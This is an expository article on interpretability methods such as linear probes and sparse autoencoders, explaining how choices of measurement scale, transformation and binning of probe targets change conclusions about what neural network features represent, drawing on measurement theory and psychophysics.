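# How measurement scale choices shape conclusions about what neural features represent

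## Probes, features and labels

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks learn and how they compute their outputs. Researchers often ask whether a network represents a given concept, such as the size of a number, the year someone died, or the mood of a sentence. They mostly answer by fitting a simple formula that predicts the concept from the network's intermediate values, or by picking out one component of the network and writing a short label for whatever makes it active. Either way, someone must first express the concept as numbers or categories. The size of a number can be recorded as the number itself, as its logarithm, or as "small", "medium" or "large". These codings space the same cases differently, and some keep more detail than others, so a finding that holds under one coding may fail under another.

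### Activations and layers

Most current language models are transformers, networks that split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and process them through a stack of layers. For every token, the model keeps a running list of numbers, usually called the residual stream. Each layer reads this list and adds two updates to it, one from attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and one from the multilayer perceptron, a small network that transforms each token's list separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the residual stream as a shared channel between the model's components. An activation is any number, or list of numbers, that a network computes internally while it processes an input. A list of 4,096 activations is also a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, which is why researchers refer to directions and distances in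 "activation space".

### How researchers fit a linear probe

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, define a probe as a light predictor that researchers train on activations while the network itself stays frozen. They keep it light on purpose: a powerful probe could learn the task by itself, and its success would then be poor evidence about the network. The commonest kind is the linear probe,

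ŷ = w·h + b

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each entry of h by its weight, adds up the results and adds b. The output ŷ is an estimate of the target y, the number that stands for the concept.

A well-known experiment shows the procedure. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures through Meta's Llama-2 models and stored the activation at the last token of each name. The targets were latitude and longitude for the places and year of death for the people. Fitting the probe means choosing the w and b that minimise

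Σ (y − w·h − b)² + λ‖w‖²

over the training examples. The sum on the left is the squared prediction error. The term on the right is the ridge penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights. Without it, a probe with 4,096 to 8,192 weights, the range in Llama-2, can memorise accidents of its training set. A larger λ holds the weights closer to zero. Gurnee and Tegmark picked λ by cross-validation, which means fitting on part of the training data and checking on the rest.

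The penalty makes a ridge probe depend on the units of the activations. If someone doubles one entry in every activation, the probe can halve the matching weight and make the same predictions, but that weight then adds only a quarter as much to the penalty. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) proves this dependence in general form.

For a score, researchers turn to held-out data, examples that played no part in the fitting. The usual measure is R², the share of the target's variance that the predictions account for:

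R² = 1 − Σ (y − ŷ)² / Σ (y − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the mean of the targets. Take targets of 1, 2 and 3 and predictions of 1.5, 2 and 2.5. The squared errors add up to 0.5, against 2 for guessing the mean every time, so R² is 0.75. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing the mean scores 0, and a worse guesser goes negative. In the largest Llama-2 model Gurnee and Tegmark obtained 0.91 for places worldwide and 0.84 for year of death, but only 0.36 for places within New York City. A concept that a linear probe can predict on held-out data is linearly decodable.

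The probes described so far are regression probes, which predict a quantity. A classification probe predicts a category. With two categories, it computes the same weighted sum and uses an S-shaped curve to convert it to a probability between 0 and 1. It is usually scored by accuracy, the share of cases it gets right. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) fitted both kinds to models reading questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" The regression probe predicted the base-2 logarithm of each number, while the classification probe predicted only whether the first number was larger. With more than two categories, a classification probe computes one weighted sum per category and picks the category with the highest sum. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) includes a probe of this type for single digits. If the digit is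 8, answering 7 lowers such a probe's accuracy as much as answering 1.

Principal component analysis uses no target. It finds the direction along which the activations for a set of inputs vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. The leading components depend on the inputs chosen and may not match any concept the analyst has in mind.

### Neurons, directions and sparse-autoencoder features

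Labelling starts with a unit inside the network, called a feature, and the analyst looks for what activates it. The simplest candidate is a neuron, a single entry in a layer's activations. But many neurons respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human reader. Barez and colleagues call this polysemanticity, and it has led researchers towards directions in activation space, which combine many neurons in fixed proportions.

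A sparse autoencoder is a way of finding such directions without naming concepts in advance. It is a second network with two steps. The encoder computes a strength for each of a very large set of features, by taking a weighted sum of the activation and setting negative results to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as

h ≈ c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where c is a constant list, each d is a feature's direction and each f its strength. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalises the total strength of the features, so that only a few are active at once. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of these on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. On average fewer than 300 were active on any token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The method has costs too: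 65% of the features in the largest version never became active in a sample of ten million tokens.

This process produces each feature as a direction with no name. To name it, researchers rank texts by how strongly they activate the feature, read the top of the list and write down what the passages share. Templeton and colleagues illustrated each feature with examples from its top 20 texts. For one feature, these all mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, and that became its label. They then had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade activating passages from 0 (the label is unrelated to the text) to 3 (the label cleanly identifies the activating words). The label "Golden Gate Bridge" names a category even though the feature's strength varies by degree, and the top 20 texts all come from the high end of that range.

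### The linear representation hypothesis

Linear probes and sparse autoencoders both rely on the linear representation hypothesis. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. They trace its current popularity to 2022 work by Nelson Elhage and colleagues, who held that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lewis Smith later distinguished a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features a network uses are linear directions, from a weak version, that some are. Researchers have already found counterexamples to the strong version, such as days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute because it allows for features that are not linear directions.

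Lee and colleagues propose a stricter wording, in which a claim of linear representation names the model, the place inside it, the feature and the data. Specifying the feature means stating what values it can take, which value each input has, how to score errors and how much error to tolerate. The feature is linearly represented if some linear readout stays within that tolerance. Under this definition, n and log n are different features, and a model can linearly represent one but not the other.

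Their wording also separates forming a representation from using it, which other definitions combine. Barez and colleagues, for example, define a linear feature as a direction whose presence can be measured in the activations and whose addition changes the model's behaviour accordingly. They regard the linear representation hypothesis as a useful approximation in some settings, not a law. Yao and colleagues object that the word "linear" covers different mathematical objects, such as a constant offset between activations and a rule for reading activations (a readout). Doubling one coordinate of the space doubles the matching entry of the offset but halves the matching weight of the readout. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) similarly distinguishes features that enter the activations linearly from features that a linear readout can recover.

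### Decoding, dominance and use

When a paper reports that a model "represents" number or time, the claim may be that a linear probe can decode the concept, that the concept dominates the variation in the activations, or that the model uses the concept, and each of these needs its own evidence.

Decoding is the easiest result to establish and to over-interpret. Gurnee and Tegmark noted that their probe could predict latitude well even if the model encoded only which country a place is in. The probe could give each country's direction a weight equal to that country's latitude, so the geometry would come entirely from the probe's training targets. They therefore refitted the probes with whole countries left out. Errors on the missing countries roughly doubled but stayed well below chance level, which they took as weak evidence that the model encodes more than country membership. Barenholtz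 (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, replaced the model's activations with static word vectors, which record only which words occur together in a body of text. Probes on these vectors still reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for the same places, so much of what a probe finds may be available from word associations alone.

A feature can explain little of a layer's variance even when the network computes it without error. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a small network that learned an easy and a hard yes-or-no judgement about its input and got both right on every test case. In its last internal layer, the easy judgement explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%, so anyone looking only at the leading principal components would have missed the hard one. Components that explain much of the variance can also represent a feature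 poorly. AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, applied principal component analysis to activations for numbers in Llama-3.1-8B. The projection captured 48% of the variance but put the numbers in order poorly, with a rank correlation of 0.41. A projection fitted to the numbers themselves, at a nearby layer, reached 0.93.

A probe can decode information that a model does not reliably use. In seven open models tested by Yuchi and colleagues, classification probes picked the larger number in 93.5% to 98.9% of cases, but the same models were right only 50% to 70% of the time when asked directly, where guessing would score 50%. To test use, a researcher has to change the activation and see whether the output changes to match. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) first looks for a linear direction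 that encodes whether the next word starts with a vowel sound, then tests whether that direction affects the model's choice between "a" and "an".

### Three choices about the target

The choice of labels for a probe can change whether a feature appears to be linearly represented. Lee and colleagues give the example of OthelloGPT, a model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes that classified stones as black or white were only 62% to 75% accurate, which looked like evidence against a linear representation. When researchers relabeled the same stones as "mine" and "yours", from the viewpoint of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99%.

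For graded concepts the analyst has three such choices to make: scale type, transformation and binning. The size of a number illustrates them all.

| n | log₁₀ n | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.70 | small |
| 50 | 1.70 | small |
| 500 | 2.70 | medium |
| 5,000 | 3.70 | large |

Scale type concerns which facts about the numbers are meaningful, such as only their order or also the distances between them. Gurnee and Tegmark reported both R², which depends on distances, and a rank correlation, which depends only on order. As they increased the number of principal components available to the probe from a small starting number, the rank correlation rose much faster than R².

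A log transformation keeps the order of values but changes their spacing. The steps from 5 to 50 and from 500 to 5,000 are 45 and 4,500 on the original scale, but both are 1 on a log₁₀ scale. Suppose a probe answers 10 for the number 5, and 5,500 for the number 5,000. Measured on n, the squared error for 5,000 is ten thousand times the squared error for 5. Measured on log₁₀ n, the squared error for 5 is about fifty times the other. A probe trained on n therefore tends to learn different weights from one trained on log₁₀ n. Yuchi and colleagues trained their regression probes on log₂ n, whereas AlQuabeh and colleagues fitted their supervised projection to n itself. Sometimes researchers choose the scale for statistical convenience, based on the data rather than the network. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, probed the logarithm of a quantity because taking logs reduced the skew of its distribution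 from 3.9 to −0.6.

Binning replaces the graded quantity with a few categories. In the table, 5 and 50 fall in the same category, so training a probe on these categories does not reward it for telling them apart. The analyst chooses the cut-offs, here 100 and 1,000. With these cut-offs, neither of the two misses above counts as an error, because 5 and 10 are both small and 5,000 and 5,500 are both large. If the lower cut-off were 10 instead, answering 10 for 5 would count as an error.

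## Scale types and which claims survive a change of scale

Some recodings of a target, such as converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit, change only the notation, while others add or remove information about what is being measured. Measurement theory provides a test for telling these apart, and the same test separates claims about a network that hold on every equally good scale from claims that hold only on the scale the researcher happened to pick.

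### Stevens's scale types

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether anyone could measure human sensation. By its final report in 1940, the 19 members still disagreed, mainly about what "measurement" meant. Their test case was a loudness scale that the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens had helped build. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), Stevens replied that measurement is any assignment of numerals to objects or events by a rule, and that different rules produce different kinds of scale. He classified scales by the ways one could transform their values and still use them for all the same purposes. A transformation is admissible if the new values represent the same facts equally well.

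| Scale type | Facts the numbers record | Admissible transformations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | same or different | any one-to-one relabelling | numbers on football shirts |
| Ordinal | also greater or less | any increasing function | hardness of minerals |
| Interval | also equal differences | x′ = ax + b, with a > 0 | Celsius temperature, calendar dates |
| Ratio | also equal ratios | x′ = ax, with a > 0 | length, weight, duration |
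| Absolute | the number itself | only x′ = x | counts |

The absolute type was added later. Stevens classed counts as ratio scales, but counting has a natural unit, one item, so there is no unit to choose.

Each row allows fewer recodings than the row above it, so more statements survive them. Dates on one calendar convert to dates on another by x′ = ax + b, so "the year 2000 is twice the year 1000" is true on one calendar and false on another. A period of 20 years is twice as long as a period of 10 on all of them. Measurement theorists call a claim meaningful if no admissible transformation changes its truth. A claim that is not meaningful in this technical sense can still be correct about the numerals in a file, but it does not describe the attribute the numerals represent.

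Stevens applied the same test to statistics. An order-preserving recoding never changes which case is at the median, but it can change which case is at the mean unless it is linear. Strictly, then, means and standard deviations should not be used with ordinal data. Stevens nevertheless allowed them "a kind of pragmatic sanction" because they had led to fruitful results in many cases.

Suppose two people rate the harmfulness of two texts from 1 to 4. Text A receives 3 and 3, and text B receives 1 and 4. The means are 3 and 2.5, so A looks more harmful. If the ratings record only order, a researcher could equally well replace 4 with 9, since 9 still exceeds 3. The means are then 3 and 5, so B looks more harmful. Any top rating above 5 makes B look more harmful, and a top rating of exactly 5 produces a tie.

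Some comparisons of means are less fragile. If text B had received 1 and 3, A's lower rating would be higher than B's, and their higher ratings would be equal. Every increasing recoding preserves those two facts, so none could give B the higher mean. When this pattern, called stochastic dominance, holds, ordinal data are enough to determine which mean is higher.

### Representation and uniqueness

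Stevens's classification does not provide a way to show that an attribute belongs to one scale type rather than another. The representational theory of measurement uses theorems to do this. Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, organised the subject around the problems of representation, uniqueness and meaningfulness. From 1971, David Krantz, Duncan Luce, Patrick Suppes and Amos Tversky expanded it into a large body of axioms and proofs.

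Hand (1996), in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*, explains the approach with rigid rods. It starts with an empirical structure, which is a set of objects and the observable relations among them. If two rods lie side by side with their left ends together, one can see whether rod x is at least as long as rod y. The goal is to assign each rod x a number M(x) so that M(x) ≥ M(y) exactly when x is at least as long as y. Many assignments do this, because any increasing function of one that works also works. If this were the only relation observed, length would be an ordinal scale.

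Rods can also be combined. Two rods x and y laid end to end match some third rod in length, and we can require the number for the combined rod to equal M(x) + M(y). Squaring the numbers no longer works, because rods of 1 and 2 combine to make 3, but their squares, 1 and 4, do not add up to 9. Multiplying every number by the same positive constant still works, as when changing from inches to centimetres.

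A representation theorem lists the axioms that objects must satisfy for an assignment of numbers to represent the relations among them. A uniqueness theorem states how any two such assignments are related. When the objects are rods and the relations concern their length, any two assignments differ only by a positive factor, so choosing a unit fixes the measure (Narens and Luce, 1986). Length is therefore a ratio scale. The scale type depends on the relations among the rods and on the decision to represent those relations, so it can't be determined from the numerals alone.

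### Difference measurement

Most concepts of interest in probing have nothing like the end-to-end operation. Carpentras and Quayle (2022), in *The psychometric house-of-mirrors*, point out that nobody can join two equally happy people to make one person who is twice as happy. Difference measurement needs less. It starts from comparisons of gaps: is the step from a to b at least as large as the step from c to d? The goal is a scale φ on which

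a→b is at least as large as c→d exactly when φ(b) − φ(a) ≥ φ(d) − φ(c)

Such a scale exists if the comparisons satisfy five axioms, given here informally.

1. The comparisons rank all steps without gaps or cycles.
2. Reversing two steps reverses their order. If a→b is at least as large as c→d, then d→c is at least as large as b→a.
3. Larger steps add up to larger steps. If a→b is at least as large as a′→b′, and b→c at least as large as b′→c′, then a→c is at least as large as a′→c′.
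4. There are enough items. Inside any large step, some item marks off an exact copy of a smaller one, starting from either end.
5. No step is infinitely larger than another, so a finite number of copies of a small step always covers a large one.

Under these axioms, any two successful scales are related by φ′ = αφ + β with α > 0, so φ is an interval scale. Ordinal judgements about which of two gaps is larger, with no information about how much larger, are therefore enough to determine the relative spacing of the items.

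For example, we can scale three texts of increasing harm, t₁, t₂ and t₃, by setting φ(t₁) = 0 and φ(t₃) = 1. Their order alone allows φ(t₂) to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If judges find the step from t₁ to t₂ smaller than the step from t₂ to t₃, then φ(t₂) is below 1/2. If they also place a fourth text, u, exactly midway between t₂ and t₃, and find the step from t₁ to t₂ larger than the step from t₂ to u, then φ(t₂) must exceed (1 − φ(t₂))/2, so it is above 1/3. This narrows the range from (0, 1) to (1/3, 1/2). More texts narrow it further, and the fourth and fifth axioms guarantee that the process converges to a single value.

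Data could refute some of the axioms. If judges violated the third, for example, no scale of this kind would represent their comparisons. An ordinary set of harm ratings contains no comparisons of gaps, so it provides no evidence for or against equal spacing. Besides gap comparisons, additive conjoint measurement can provide such evidence by deriving spacing from how two factors offset each other.

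### Common probe targets

*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) observes that AI evaluation rarely engages with modern measurement theory. The theory suggests the following classification for the targets that matter most in probing.

| Target | Scale type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Token count | absolute | the unit is one token |
| Calendar year | interval | the starting year is a convention |
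| Size of a number | absolute for the integer itself; open for magnitude as a person or model treats it | see the last part of this section |
| Probability | absolute | 0 and 1 both have fixed meanings |
| Star rating | ordinal | nothing shows that the stars are equal steps |
| Harm rating | ordinal at best | some harms may not be comparable |
| A language model's 0–10 score | ordinal at best | even the order needs checking |

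Calendar years show why scale type matters when choosing a transformation. For the years 1910, 1950 and 2000, the first gap is 0.8 times the second, and this ratio is the same on every calendar. After taking logs of the ordinary dates, the ratio is still about 0.8, because all three numbers are close to 2,000. But if years are counted from 1900, the values are 10, 50 and 100, and after taking logs the first gap is 2.3 times the second. Whether the logarithm of the year is linearly decodable therefore depends on where the calendar starts. The logarithm of a duration doesn't have this problem, because a change of unit multiplies every duration by a constant, which only adds a constant to every logarithm.

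Probability is harder to place in Stevens's scheme. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, question where fractions belong, since they are bounded at both ends and cannot be shifted freely. The answer depends on what the probability is used for. As a statement about frequencies, 0.9 has a definite meaning and no recoding is equivalent. As a measure of how confident someone feels, log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), are an alternative to probability. The step from 0.5 to 0.9 is much larger than the step from 0.9 to 0.99 in probability (0.4 versus 0.09), but slightly smaller in natural log-odds (2.2 versus 2.4).

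Stumme, Dürrschnabel and Hanika (2023), in *Towards Ordinal Data Science*, give two conditions for using numbers to represent a hierarchy: every pair of items must be comparable, and the sizes of the differences must be meaningful. German school grades fail the second condition, since nobody has shown that the gap between "very good" and "good" equals the gap between "sufficient" and "fail". Harm may fail the first as well. A racial insult and instructions for fraud do different kinds of damage, but a single harm rating puts them in one order.

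Two reasonable ratings of the same attribute can also space its levels differently. Carpentras and Quayle used a survey in which more than 140,000 people answered five questions about trust in science. They built one trust score from questions 1 to 3 and another from questions 3 to 5. People who scored 4 on one scale averaged about 4 on the other, but people who scored 10 averaged about 7. A probe trained on one score would therefore have differently spaced targets from a probe trained on the other.

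A language model's score out of ten has the same weakness, and the model may also output 8 often because people often write 8 in reviews. A researcher who uses such scores as targets should first check that higher scores go with more of the attribute, before considering whether the steps between scores are equal.

### What "linearly encoded" can mean on each scale

Papers often describe a concept as "linearly encoded" when a linear probe predicts it well. That claim survives any affine recoding of the target, which means multiplying it by a constant and adding another. For example, a probe for year of death has the same R² whichever calendar the researcher uses. If w·h + b predicts y, then αw·h + αb + β predicts αy + β with errors α times as large. The squared errors and the variance of the target both grow by α², so R², which is 1 minus their ratio, stays the same. This also holds with a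 ridge penalty, because the squared weights grow by α² too, so the best probe for the new target is the old one rescaled in the same way.

There is no such guarantee for an increasing but nonlinear recoding. Suppose a single activation has values 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four texts with harm ratings 1, 2, 3 and 4. The probe ŷ = h fits perfectly, with an R² of 1. If the top rating is recoded as 9, as before, the best straight line is ŷ = 2.5h − 2.5, which predicts 0, 2.5, 5 and 7.5 for targets of 1, 2, 3 and 9, and R² falls to 0.81. The texts and activations are the same, and there is no reason to prefer either set of targets if the scale is ordinal.

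The predictions still put the four texts in the right order. Ordinal ratings can support the claim that some direction w exists for which w·h is larger for one text than for another whenever raters placed the first above the second. This claim depends only on order, so no increasing recoding of the ratings can make it false. A claim that equal steps in harm produce equal steps along w requires an interval scale. A claim that the readout doubles when the quantity doubles requires a ratio scale and a probe whose constant b is zero.

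In practice no direction orders every pair correctly, so researchers report a rank correlation or the share of pairs in the right order. Stevens complained in 1946 that even rank correlation assumes equal spacing between successive ranks, although a table in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, adapted from his 1959 version, lists it with the ordinal statistics. Recoding the ratings without changing their order does not change a fixed probe's score, because the ranks stay the same.

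But as with n and log n, probes fitted by squared error to 1, 2, 3, 4 and to 1, 2, 3, 9 will usually have different weights, and they may order new texts differently. Reporting a rank correlation at the end does not remove the effect of the spacing used in training. To keep the whole procedure ordinal, one can train on pairs of texts, with an objective that rewards positive values of w·(h_a − h_b) whenever a has the higher rating.

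### A real case: school test scores

Economists commonly treat school test scores as an interval scale. Bond and Lang (2012), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, argue that the scores are ordinal, because a test can show who has mastered more without showing how much each further skill is worth.

They begin with an imagined test of three skills that children learn in a fixed order. In a sample of 20 Black and 20 white children, two in each group have mastered none of the skills and two have mastered all three. Of the other 16 Black children, 14 have mastered one skill and two have mastered two. Of the other 16 white children, two have mastered one skill and 14 have mastered two. If each skill counts for one point, the gap between the group means is 0.6 points, or 0.73 standard deviations. If the second skill is worth almost nothing, the gap disappears, since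 each group has 16 children at the two middle levels. If only the second skill counts, the gap is 1.20 standard deviations.

Bond and Lang then examined two American reading tests, the Peabody Individual Achievement Test (PIAT) and the test in the Early Childhood Longitudinal Study (ECLS-K). For each, they searched for the order-preserving recodings that made the gap, measured in standard deviations, grow least and most between kindergarten and third grade.

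| Test | Scale | Kindergarten | Third grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIAT | published | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| PIAT | least growth | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| PIAT | most growth | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| ECLS-K | published | 0.40 | about 0.75 |
| ECLS-K | least growth | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| ECLS-K | most growth | 0.11 | 0.73 |

How much the gap grows in the first years of school depends on the scale. It grows sharply on the published scales, which could suggest that schools help widen it, but the PIAT gap almost closes on another scale that keeps the same ordering of children. The extreme PIAT scales are close to step functions, with long flat stretches and sudden jumps, and Bond and Lang consider them probably implausible. For the ECLS-K they allowed only smooth curves, and growth in the gap still ranged from 0.05 to 0.62. The third-grade gap on that test is more robust, at half a standard deviation or more on all three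 scales.

Bounds this wide are of little use, so Bond and Lang looked for outside evidence about the spacing. They tried choosing the scale on which early scores best predict later ones, which raised the correlation between the kindergarten and third-grade tests in the ECLS-K from 0.54 to 0.62. In a later paper, *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test-Score Gap in Grades K-7*, they replaced each score with the average amount of education that children with that score eventually completed. After they corrected for measurement error, the gap was large and roughly constant across the grades. Education has its own units, so the rescaled gap has a definite meaning, though it measures something narrower than the difference in the children's reading ability.

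### The dispute over scale types and statistics

Many statisticians have rejected Stevens's restrictions. The most famous attack is Lord's *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (1953), a two-page story about a retired professor who sells two-digit shirt numbers to football teams from a vending machine. The freshmen complain that theirs are too low, and the professor suspects tampering. A statistician finds that the numbers in the machine have a mean of 54.3 and a standard deviation of 16.0, while the freshmen's 1,600 numbers average 50.3. The standard error for 1,600 draws is 16/√1,600 = 0.4, so the freshmen's mean is 10 standard errors too low. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, puts the chance of such a result below 1 in 100. When the professor objects that one cannot add numbers that serve only as names, the statistician answers that "the numbers don't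 remember where they came from". The test gives a sensible answer even though it looks illegitimate for a nominal scale.

Bennett (1954), in *On the Statistical Mistreatment of Index Numbers*, replied that the freshmen were complaining about how high or low the numbers were, not using them as names. Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009), in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*, developed this into a proof. The statistician's conclusion concerns the machine's bias, meaning how far its contents lean towards low numbers. Two machines can be combined by drawing from each in turn, and the combined bias is the average of the two. The paper shows that this averaging operation satisfies axioms for an interval scale, with the mean as its measure. So the statistician took the mean of an interval-scale attribute, as Stevens would allow. Numerals that are nominal when they identify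 players can therefore still be used to measure a machine's bias on an interval scale.

Velleman and Wilkinson argue that scale type depends on the question and on what else one knows, so data have no fixed scale type. In their example, guests at a reception received consecutively numbered raffle tickets, and the winning number was 126. One guest compared it with her own ticket, which is a nominal use. She then remarked that there did not seem to be 126 people in the room, which treats the number as a count. Velleman and Wilkinson also object to treating measurements on a slightly uneven scale as ranks, because this discards most of their information, and to rules that stop an analyst from noticing an unexpected pattern.

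These are good arguments against choosing a statistical method by looking up the scale type in a chart, but they are much weaker as objections to using meaningfulness to check conclusions. Velleman and Wilkinson themselves recommend that analysts, after reaching a conclusion, ask whether the scale it requires is reasonable for the data. A researcher using a probe would therefore explore with any target and any score, then ask which recodings would overturn the claim in the paper's abstract.

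Evidence also supports their point about slight unevenness. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, extended the argument about test scores to happiness ratings and found that order-preserving recodings could reverse standard findings. Kaiser and Vendrik (2021), in *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research*, replied that reversals require people to use the rating scale in a strongly non-linear way. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, measured how often reversals are possible by reproducing 73 papers with more than 28,000 estimated effects. About 60% of the results could change sign under some order-preserving recoding, but only about 25% could under recodings as mild as those found in experiments on how people use rating scales. The relative sizes of effects were less reliable than their signs.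 For example, the income that would offset unemployment varied substantially even under mild recodings.

Kaiser and Lepinteur measure the severity of a recoding by how unequal its steps are. They scale the steps between neighbouring ratings to add up to 1, take their standard deviation and divide it by the largest value it could have. The score runs from 0, when all steps are equal, to 1, when one step covers the whole distance. In the earlier example, replacing 4 with 9 scores 0.63, but a recoding that scores 0.25 is enough to make texts A and B tie. Reporting the mildest recoding that overturns a result is more informative than reporting only that one exists.

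As Hand recounts, the psychologist Joel Michell raised a deeper objection by describing the controversy as a "clash of paradigms" between theories of measurement. The limits on statistics follow from the representational theory, in which numbers stand for observable relations. Under an operational theory, a measurement is whatever a well-specified procedure produces, and it is useful mainly for prediction. Under the classical theory, to measure is to discover how many units of a quantity something contains, and whether an attribute is a quantity at all is a factual question. If harm were a genuine quantity, its order-preserving recodings would not be equally good, and at most one spacing would be right. This is little help to a researcher with only ordinal ratings, who can't tell from the ratings which spacing that is. The operational view does suit some uses of probes. If a company wants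 a filter that predicts its moderators' ratings, squared error on those ratings is a sensible score, and no further theory is necessary.

### When the target is a known number

Many probing studies can avoid this dispute because their targets did not have to be measured. Yuchi and colleagues trained a probe on the base-2 logarithm of numbers in a prompt. For the number 580, that logarithm is 9.18 by definition and does not depend on an instrument with an arbitrary unit. "The logarithm of n is linearly decodable from this layer" and "n is linearly decodable from this layer" are then both facts about the activations and a known function. Both can be true of the same layer, and Lee and colleagues' definition already treats n and log n as two features. An objector can fairly say that scale types have no bearing on either result.

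The objection is correct for claims about the numbers, but scale type starts to matter when the claim is about the concept, as in "the model represents magnitude logarithmically". Magnitude here means how the model treats numbers, which a researcher could code as either n or log n. To give it a spacing, the researcher has to name an empirical structure, such as which of two pairs of numbers the model treats as further apart. If the model treated all pairs with equal ratios as equally far apart (10 and 20 as far apart as 100 and 200, for example), and if its comparisons satisfied the axioms of difference measurement, then the logarithm would be the right interval scale for that relation, up to a choice of unit and zero. A high R² for log n does not test whether either condition holds.

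Ratings can be defended in the same way. "The numeral that the rater clicked is linearly decodable" is also a plain fact, and it stays true however harm is recoded. However, readers care about the number 580 itself, while they care about a clicked 4 only as a sign of how harmful a text is. For claims about harm, the ratings support a direction that orders texts as the raters did, but showing that equal steps along it are equal differences in harm requires separate evidence.

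## How psychophysics tried to measure perceived magnitude

Psychophysics studies how sensations depend on the physical stimuli that cause them. Its founders faced the same problem that arises with harm ratings, because a listener can tell which of two tones is louder without knowing which steps in loudness are equal. Researchers have tried to measure the size of these steps since the nineteenth century, and different methods have given different answers.

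### Weber's law and Fechner's logarithm

In 1834 the German physiologist Ernst Weber found that people notice a change in a stimulus only if the change is large enough relative to the stimulus. The smallest change a person can reliably detect is the just-noticeable difference. Weber's law states that it is a fixed fraction of the starting intensity:

ΔI / I = k

Here I is the intensity, ΔI is the just-noticeable difference and k is a constant, the Weber fraction, which differs between senses. For lifted weights, *Is Information in the Brain Represented in Continuous or Discrete Form?* (2018) gives a fraction of 0.02, so someone holding 100 g needs another 2 g to notice a difference, and someone holding 1 kg needs another 20 g.

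Weber's law describes which weights people can tell apart, but it doesn't measure how heavy they feel. In 1860, Gustav Fechner used people's ability to tell stimuli apart to measure perceived magnitude, by counting just-noticeable differences.

1. Start from a weight I₀ and keep adding one just-noticeable difference. By Weber's law, each step multiplies the weight by 1 + k, so after n steps I = I₀(1 + k)ⁿ.
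2. Solve for the number of steps: n = ln(I/I₀) / ln(1 + k). With k = 0.02, there are 35 steps from 100 g to 200 g and another 35 from 200 g to 400 g.
3. Assume that every step adds the same amount, u, to the sensation. Then S = u·n.
4. Combine the two formulas: S = c·ln(I/I₀), where c = u / ln(1 + k).

Steps 1, 2 and 4 are arithmetic, but the logarithm also depends on step 3, which is an assumption. A discrimination experiment can't test that assumption, because participants report only whether two weights differ, not how much heavier one feels. *Neural scaling laws for an uncertain world* (2016) describes Fechner's inference as only seemingly straightforward.

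Suppose instead that each just-noticeable difference raises the sensation by 1% of its current level. After n steps the sensation is S₀ × 1.01ⁿ, and substituting for n gives S ≈ S₀(I/I₀)^0.5, so sensation grows roughly with the square root of the weight. The 35 steps from 100 g to 200 g multiply it by 1.42, as do the next 35, from 200 g to 400 g. This rule and Fechner's fit the same thresholds perfectly, but the second doubling adds more sensation than the first under this rule and the same amount under Fechner's.

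Fechner's formula also breaks down near zero intensity, where the logarithm falls to minus infinity. *Psychophysical laws as reflection of mental space properties* (2018) describes a common fix, which replaces I with I + η in both laws. The constant η represents noise in the sense organ and matters only for weak stimuli.

### Stevens's power law

S. S. Stevens, who devised the scale types, thought that researchers should ask people about their sensations directly. In his method of magnitude estimation, a listener hears a tone and gives a number for its loudness. If the next tone seems twice as loud, the listener should give a number twice as large. Stevens (1957), in *On the psychophysical law*, concluded that for brightness, loudness, heaviness and similar attributes, equal ratios between stimuli produce equal ratios between sensations. The relation that has this property is a power function:

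S = a·I^β

The exponent β depends on the sense, and the constant a depends only on the unit. The function plots as a straight line with slope β when both axes are logarithmic.

| Attribute | Exponent β | Doubling the stimulus multiplies the estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small patch of light | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| Smell of coffee | 0.55 | 1.5 |
| Loudness, heard with both ears | 0.60 | 1.5 |
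| Visual area | 0.70 | 1.6 |
| Length of a line | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| Heaviness | 1.45 | 2.7 |
| Electric shock | 3.50 | 11.3 |

For heaviness, each extra gram adds less sensation than the one before on Fechner's logarithmic scale, but more on Stevens's power-law scale, where the exponent is 1.45.

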